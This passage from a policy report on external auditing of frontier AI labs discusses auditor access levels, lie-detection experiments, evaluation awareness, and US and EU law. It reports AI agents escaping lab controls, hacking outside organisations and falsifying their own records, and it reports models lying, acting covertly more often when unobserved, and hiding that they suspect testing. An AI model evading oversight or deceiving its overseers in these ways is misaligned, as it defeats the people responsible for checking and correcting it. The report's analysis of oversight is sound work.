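| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Examples | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
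| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one internal layer |

**Fairness.** The auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Seeing the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. With a reasonably large auditor, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. The gap is a property of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them. If an auditor compares 50 yes-or-no answers from each group, and about half are yes, the standard error of the estimated gap is 10 percentage points. With 5,000 answers from each group, it is 1 point.

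In the **falsified answers** setting, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. A lender, for example, might report the decision on a similar applicant who got the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues measured success with AUROC, the probability that the auditor finds a randomly chosen falsified answer more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An auditor who guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

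Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they made. A yes-or-no prediction gives no information about which input produced it. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and seeing all of its internal layers added about another 0.11. This brought the average to only about 0.69, although the best auditors scored higher.

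This finding qualifies Cen and Alur's point about faithful answers, because a black-box auditor has to trust the developer to provide access to the real model. But the result may not apply as strongly to language models, because a chatbot's long reply reveals more than a yes or no. The auditor might also catch a cheating developer by asking the released model the same questions.

**Lies.** The language models judged whether statements were true, and were sometimes told to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it got right without that instruction. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instruction.

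| Transcripts | No internal layers | One internal layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

An auditor who could see one internal layer and 100 transcripts slightly outperformed one who had 30 times as many transcripts but no access to the model's internals. The useful layer was the one closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score. A lab that worries about theft could therefore give auditors most of the benefit by showing them only that layer's activity. However, auditors working from text alone scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model, so a rule about access that suits one model may not suit another.

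Even an auditor that scores 0.98 can raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. It might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If one reply in a thousand is a lie, about 98% of the replies it flags will be honest.

The bigger problem was that the auditors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. In one, a model denied knowing something because the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it changed its answer to a multiple-choice question for the same reason. Even with full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the changed answers, the auditors did no better than guessing for two of the models. More training examples often made the results worse, probably because the auditors had learned to recognise traces of an instruction to lie rather than lying itself.

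That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to detect deception directly from a model's internals. Safety researchers worry most about lies a model tells to further its own goals, and nobody can give an auditor thousands of labelled examples of those. So an auditor will probably have to train a detector on one kind of lie and use it to catch another.

### What evaluators ask for

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

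| Level | What evaluators get | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, earlier versions, a version that answers any request, the raw chain of thought, filters they can switch off, and at least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | The probabilities of each word, retraining on their own data, and details of the lab's test methods | Large jumps in ability |
| 3 | Internal activity, any kind of retraining, full internal reports and transcripts, and more than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the result |

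They think labs could provide level 2 access today. But many recent tests did not reach level 1, if only because they were too brief. Apollo, for example, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. Charnock and colleagues also wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. The measured benefits of such access therefore come from open models or from the labs' own work.

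Some researchers say that one kind of access doesn't seem able to replace another, whereas Goyal and colleagues found that auditors can sometimes make up for limited access with more data or computing power. Both views can be right, because the answer depends on what the auditor is looking for. More queries can replace access to a model's internals in a fairness audit, but they are a poor way to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, because the auditor would have to hit on the trigger by chance.

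The strongest argument for deeper access is that models can behave well because they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When testers deleted remarks about being evaluated from o3's reasoning, the share of runs in which it acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such remarks lowered the share from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who could read only o3's answers would have underestimated how often it misbehaves.

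Some models also suspect that they are being tested without writing it down. Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos Preview and found signs of this suspicion in 6.5% of cases, but the suspicion appeared in the model's written output in only 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the suspicion inside its models during tests, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have the same tools as the lab's own testers, unless the lab can show that the evaluators don't need them. This would include access to the model's internal activity and any method the lab uses to make a model treat a test as real. Apollo would benefit from this rule, but it is reasonable, because a lab that needed a tool to trust its own results can hardly expect outsiders to reach the same conclusion without it.

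The testers in the o3 experiment, however, needed permission to edit the model's reasoning, not to see its weights. A lab could allow such edits through a controlled connection. Altering a model's internal state may also itself cause the behaviour that the tester finds, as the false confessions in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment suggest.

### What OpenAI offers

By default, OpenAI gives outside testers the models it intends to release. It gives them more access, such as a version that answers any request, when it thinks an evaluation requires it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) adds that METR and Apollo have been able to read its models' reasoning since GPT-5. The company also advises evaluators on how to get the best performance out of a model. Neither document mentions giving outsiders access to the models' internal activity or weights.

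OpenAI reasonably argues that other things can matter as much as access. When the UK's AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million in hacking exercises, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A tester with white-box access but too small a token budget could badly underestimate such a model's abilities. Equipment can also limit testers. OpenAI had outsiders review its retraining of gpt-oss rather than repeat it because few organisations outside the big labs had the equipment to repeat it.

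Deeper access also makes OpenAI's right to approve testers' publications more restrictive. One of the contract extracts OpenAI has published exempts noncommercial research on publicly available models. A tester who found a flaw by querying an early version might be able to find it again after release and publish it under that exemption. But a tester who found the flaw in a version without safeguards, or in the raw reasoning, could not reproduce the work with public access and would still need OpenAI's approval to publish it.

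### Theft, copying, privacy and cost

Labs have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access to their models. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts on the dangers, including some from frontier labs. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), rates how much each kind of access would help an attacker. Google supported the project.

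| Access | Stealing the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering with it | Getting around its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | High |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low |

The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues say some of the threats are hypothetical. But in February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

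A rival can also copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on the first model's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this to its models. Any customer can collect answers, so distillation is a weak reason to keep auditors out, though it is a better reason to limit how many answers they can take away, especially from an unreleased model. Word probabilities are more sensitive than answers, since researchers have used them to work out parts of a closed model's design.

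Privacy is a problem too, because training data and users' conversations can contain personal information, and testers have extracted training data from models just by querying them. Labs also have to spend staff time supervising testers and securing their access, and a company in a hurry may mind the delay more than the expense.

Most of the proposed answers let auditors use a model without taking it away:

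- Auditors can send their own analysis programs to the lab, which runs them on its servers and returns the results. They could develop these programs on a mock model first.
- They can work in a secure room at the lab, on machines from which they can't export files. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, similarly sends inspectors to nuclear sites.
- The lab can keep the model in a secure enclave, protected hardware that limits what anyone can see or copy.
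- It can let auditors retrain an isolated copy, so that they can't alter the model that customers use.
- It can log each session and have passwords expire automatically when the audit ends.

Each of these has problems. Enclaves are still inefficient for very large models. A remote connection can also leak more than it appears to. A lab could safely reveal a few weights, but certain combinations of weights and internal activity might let someone reconstruct many more. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting labs object to particular requests and having someone else settle the dispute.

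But secrecy can't justify refusing outsiders altogether. Labs regularly hire researchers from each other, who bring technical knowledge with them. Casper and colleagues think employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since let outside researchers work on their premises with highly confidential records, so on-site work is practical. The labs could extend the same arrangement to a model's internals.

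### Which questions black-box access can answer

Black-box access is enough when a single example, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, would prove the claim. It is also enough for measuring averages, such as error rates or differences between groups, as long as the auditor can make enough queries and trusts the answers. For these questions, a lab can help auditors more by switching off filters, raising usage limits and allowing more time than by giving them access to the model's internals.

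Black-box access is much less reliable for showing that a danger is absent, since a model may hold back or recognise the test. White-box access can reduce these doubts but can't yet remove them, because the lie detectors have failed on unfamiliar lies. A lab that has found nothing wrong and wants outsiders to confirm that its model is safe should therefore give them the deepest access it can, and still not expect certainty.

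Neither kind of access lets an auditor tell whether a lab hurried. Casper and colleagues used the term "outside-the-box" access for documents, code, training data and internal test results, and argued that these could reveal shortcuts taken during development. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their method to documents and logs, but so far the experiments have mostly tested what auditors can learn from the model. A similar experiment on records might give auditors the files from several model launches, including some where the lab had skipped a planned test, and count how often they noticed.

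## What the law lets outsiders demand

An auditor can study a lab's launch records only if the lab agrees or a law requires it to hand them over. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act now give outsiders some right to information. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The two American laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of their duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The table draws on AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) and the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). For Europe, it draws on the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

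| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 |
| What labs must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The same | A summary of training data |
| What they must report to officials | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents, and documents on request |
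| Outside inspection | None required | None required | The Commission can evaluate models |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees it | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

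The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out how a lab can meet the Act's requirements. Labs that sign it agree to give the AI Office a full safety report on each of their most advanced models, but the public may get only a summary or nothing.

SB 53 would have settled some of the 2025 arguments about late and missing safety reports. A developer must publish its report by the day it deploys a new frontier model, which means the day it makes the model available to others, whatever it calls the release. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the computing threshold, Google could not have released it as "experimental" and published a model card three weeks later. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, but under SB 53 that would have depended on how much computing it took to train, which outsiders don't usually know.

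The required report can still contain little detail. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far third parties were involved. It doesn't have to say how long the tests took, which planned tests it left out or whether anyone objected to the launch. It can redact trade secrets, but it must describe what it removed and keep the unredacted text for five years, which could help a later investigation.

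The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If launching a week early raised that week's revenue by 10%, it would add about $130 million, so a lab would gain by breaking the law even if it was certain to pay one maximum fine. The European fine, at 3% of annual turnover, is large enough to matter. It comes to about $2 billion for a company with revenue of $17 billion every quarter.

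### The Hugging Face breach under SB 53

California lets companies write their own safety rules and then has officials check the companies' statements about those rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a 13-author Carnegie Endowment report, argues that this makes sense because the companies have much of the expertise and the evidence about AI risks is still changing quickly. But the approach depends on officials learning about serious failures, and OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach.

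SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", which it defines in four ways.

| Definition | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, causing death or injury | No, nobody is known to have been hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Probably not, because the law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
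| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but without any known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth definition doesn't require injury. OpenAI's agents had escaped its controls, and outside investigators later found that some had falsified their own records. The agents were taking a hacking test, which was not obviously designed to make them deceive OpenAI. But the investigators also thought the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and someone would have to show that the episode revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the breach did not meet the threshold.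 Goyal and colleagues also write that it triggered no mandatory report.

California's legislators narrowed the definition shortly before they passed the bill. According to an Assembly analysis, one late change limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". This makes the law a poor source of early warnings, because an agent that breaks into a company without hurting anyone may reveal the same weakness as one that shuts down a hospital.

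State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, first proposed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Pho, Wiener says Newsom made a mistake by choosing the narrower law.

California had other ways to examine the breach. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The attorney general could have sued if OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level, as several critics argued, and OpenAI had not protected them as its framework required. OpenAI also had to send summaries of its internal risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These might show whether it had considered such an escape, but the public can't request them because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law.

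New York's law was not yet in force. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, so it might not cover a similar breach either. But Cooley points out that the new office can consider additional reporting requirements, which may let it require reports of such breaches without another vote by legislators. SB 53 doesn't give California's regulators a similar general power.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

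The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that its framework did not require those safeguards for this model.

SB 53 makes this a legal question, because a large developer can be fined for not following its own framework. The framework's wording gives the complaint a reasonable basis. The law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework.

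The complaint has led to no known penalty. Only the attorney general can sue, so The Midas Project cannot take the case to court itself. SB 53 also sets no deadline for a decision. Without a ruling, neither OpenAI nor its critics can be sure what the framework legally required.

SB 53 also gives labs a reason to make vaguer promises, because a specific promise is easier to break. A lab can drop a promise altogether if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. There is no evidence that SB 53 was the reason, but the law did not prevent it.

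### Which employees the law protects

Outsiders have learned more about rushed testing from leaks and resignations than from official reports, so protecting employees matters a great deal. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the employee who made the report.

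But the whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualified. An engineer who builds a product and sees a manager cancel a safety test may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but it may not help someone who reports something dangerous but legal.

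SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, so the unnamed employees who told Reuters about the German wiki could not have relied on it, even if they worked on safety. The former xAI engineer who is suing over his dismissal lost his job before the law took effect.

New York removed its special protections for AI employees when it amended the RAISE Act. The EU's AI Office has a confidential online tool where people who work with AI providers can report possible violations.

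### Europe's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission has pursued the breach further than California has. It is also asking about Anthropic, whose Claude model reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that the Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began. The companies handed over some documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the EU's requests to AI companies covered security, external evaluation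 and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that they could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It also wants to know whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

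The companies' strongest defence may be that the AI Act does not cover research, testing and development of models before they go on the market. MLex (2026) reports several arguments about whether this exemption applies.

The main argument for the companies is that the breaches happened during internal tests. Most of OpenAI's agents ran on a prototype the company never planned to sell. If the law covered every such experiment, the exemption would mean little.

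However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face is a real company. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law, thought this answer left too much legal uncertainty. He wants the law updated if the exemption covers these cases.

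The case against OpenAI looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack and was already on sale. A company that sells a model must assess and reduce the model's risks, and it would be odd if those duties lapsed when its own staff tested that model. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even if they happened during internal research.

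Whatever the courts decide about the exemption, the Commission can demand more than any American state. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". Before August, the Commission had to ask for months until Anthropic agreed to share Mythos. EU rules in force since 10 August set out how labs must give technical access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts to examine it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

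The EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the provider if it refuses. Accounts differ on what happens if a lab ignores the regulator, and both of those cited here are partly right. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told MLex that the AI Office cannot remove a model from the European market and that its greatest power is to impose fines. The Next Web says the office can restrict market access.

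The AI Office also needs enough people to use these powers. According to an Agence Europe headline from earlier in 2026, 40 of the office's 140 staff were working on AI safety. They have to cover the whole industry, and the office has sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies.

### Testing by the US government

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and announced more in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI focuses largely on national security, including hacking and biological threats. Hatheway doubts CAISI's independence, partly because it calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

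The government went beyond voluntary testing that summer. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers after officials decided that its abilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Nolan describes these interventions as having "few rules or transparency".

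The public sees very little of this testing. It knows which companies have agreements, and a company sometimes mentions that the government tested a model, as Google did with Gemini 4 Carbon. But outsiders usually can't see which tests officials ran, how long the tests took or what the results were. They also can't tell whether the restrictions on GPT-5.6 made it safer, or whether officials would treat another company's model the same way.

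California's rules are public, but the state has shown little power to stop a release. The federal government has stopped releases under rules it has barely made public. Its interventions show that a government can make a leading lab wait, but they don't give outsiders a reliable way to find out whether the lab used the time well.

### Four levels of audit

None of these laws requires a regular independent audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers would know how much confidence to place in an audit.

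| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor could conclude | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly information from the company | Whether its claims about a particular system seem justified, if that information is right | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| 2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the leading labs |
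| 3 | Still fewer assumptions, and evidence from the full range of systems and processes | The same, with much more confidence | Not yet |
| 4 | Enough evidence to test the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | Not yet |

On this scale, Apollo's three days with Astra were at or below level 1. METR's study at Anthropic was closer to level 2 because METR could interview staff and read internal records, but the study covered one question rather than the whole company.

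A level 2 audit would show much better than a model test whether a lab had put speed first. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to governance records, staff interviews, and figures on how the company divides its computing power. Such an auditor could have compared GPT-4o's test plan with the completed work and asked who set the launch date. At Anthropic, the auditor could have obtained the split between safety and capability research that METR had planned to check.

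Brundage and colleagues also want audits to continue between launches, since a small update can make an earlier audit's conclusions wrong. Those conclusions should expire when the facts behind them change. This would have mattered for the GPT-4o update that flattered users, which OpenAI released almost a year after the original model.

Supporters of audits have also turned to Congress, where proposals include the FRONTIER Act. Goyal and colleagues note that some federal legislation would require audits of frontier AI companies. A federal law could apply the same standard to every American lab, but it could also replace state laws with weaker rules. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

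### Lobbying against audits

California and New York both considered mandatory audits and then dropped them. In July 2025 a California Assembly committee added third-party audits to SB 53 despite objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The requirement was gone by September. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law was weakened after industry lobbying. New York's original RAISE Act required annual audits and prohibited labs from deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but the amended version dropped both provisions.

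Alex Bores accuses OpenAI of working against mandatory audits in Massachusetts and elsewhere. According to Axios, he also wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". His accusation is consistent with what happened to the other two bills, but he is a critic of the industry, and Axios does not describe what OpenAI did in Massachusetts.

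The companies' main public argument is that many different state laws are a burden. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all made this argument while California was considering SB 53. The complaint has some basis, since states had passed more than 100 AI laws in a year. But it is a better argument for one national audit rule than for no audits, and it is weaker now that New York has copied much of California's law.

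In August 2026, a month after disclosing the breach, OpenAI urged California to adopt stricter rules that would require labs to monitor new models during training and testing and to strengthen their security (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed rules could also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford.

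That may be so, but monitoring would have helped with the failure OpenAI had just experienced. However, OpenAI was asking for rules it was already adopting. A monitoring rule would also leave the company in charge of its own monitors, whereas an audit would let someone else check them. OpenAI says it is also preparing a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, which no government has yet required.

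### Box-ticking, soft auditors and rule-breakers

Audits can turn into box-ticking, as Brundage and colleagues warn. An auditor who only confirmed that OpenAI had run its planned tests would have approved the flattering GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had no test for flattery. To avoid this, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and widen their inquiries when they find something unexpected. That would make audits harder to predict and compare, but also harder for labs to game than a fixed checklist.

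Auditors may also go easy on a company that pays them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts so that labs can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Such moves are common. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

Auditors can depend on labs even when labs don't pay them. METR takes no money for its evaluations, but has acknowledged that its need for good relations with labs affects how it writes. A law requiring labs to give auditors access would reduce that pressure, because a lab could no longer keep out everyone who criticised it. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the American board that oversees company accountants.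 New York's new law charges large developers a fee to help fund their regulator. A similar fee could pay for auditors that the regulator chooses, so labs would fund the audits without controlling who does them.

The hardest objection to answer is that rules slow down only the companies that obey them. A Chinese lab that does no business in California or Europe can ignore their laws, and Scannell notes that a model may remain available online even if a regulator tries to restrict it. An audit that delayed every American launch by months would therefore put American labs at a disadvantage.

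Among the leading American labs, though, a common rule makes caution less of a commercial disadvantage, because no lab loses selling time by being the only one to finish the required checks. The EU's rules also apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. And much of an audit need not delay a launch, because auditors can examine a lab's records, security and decision-making while the lab is still training the model.
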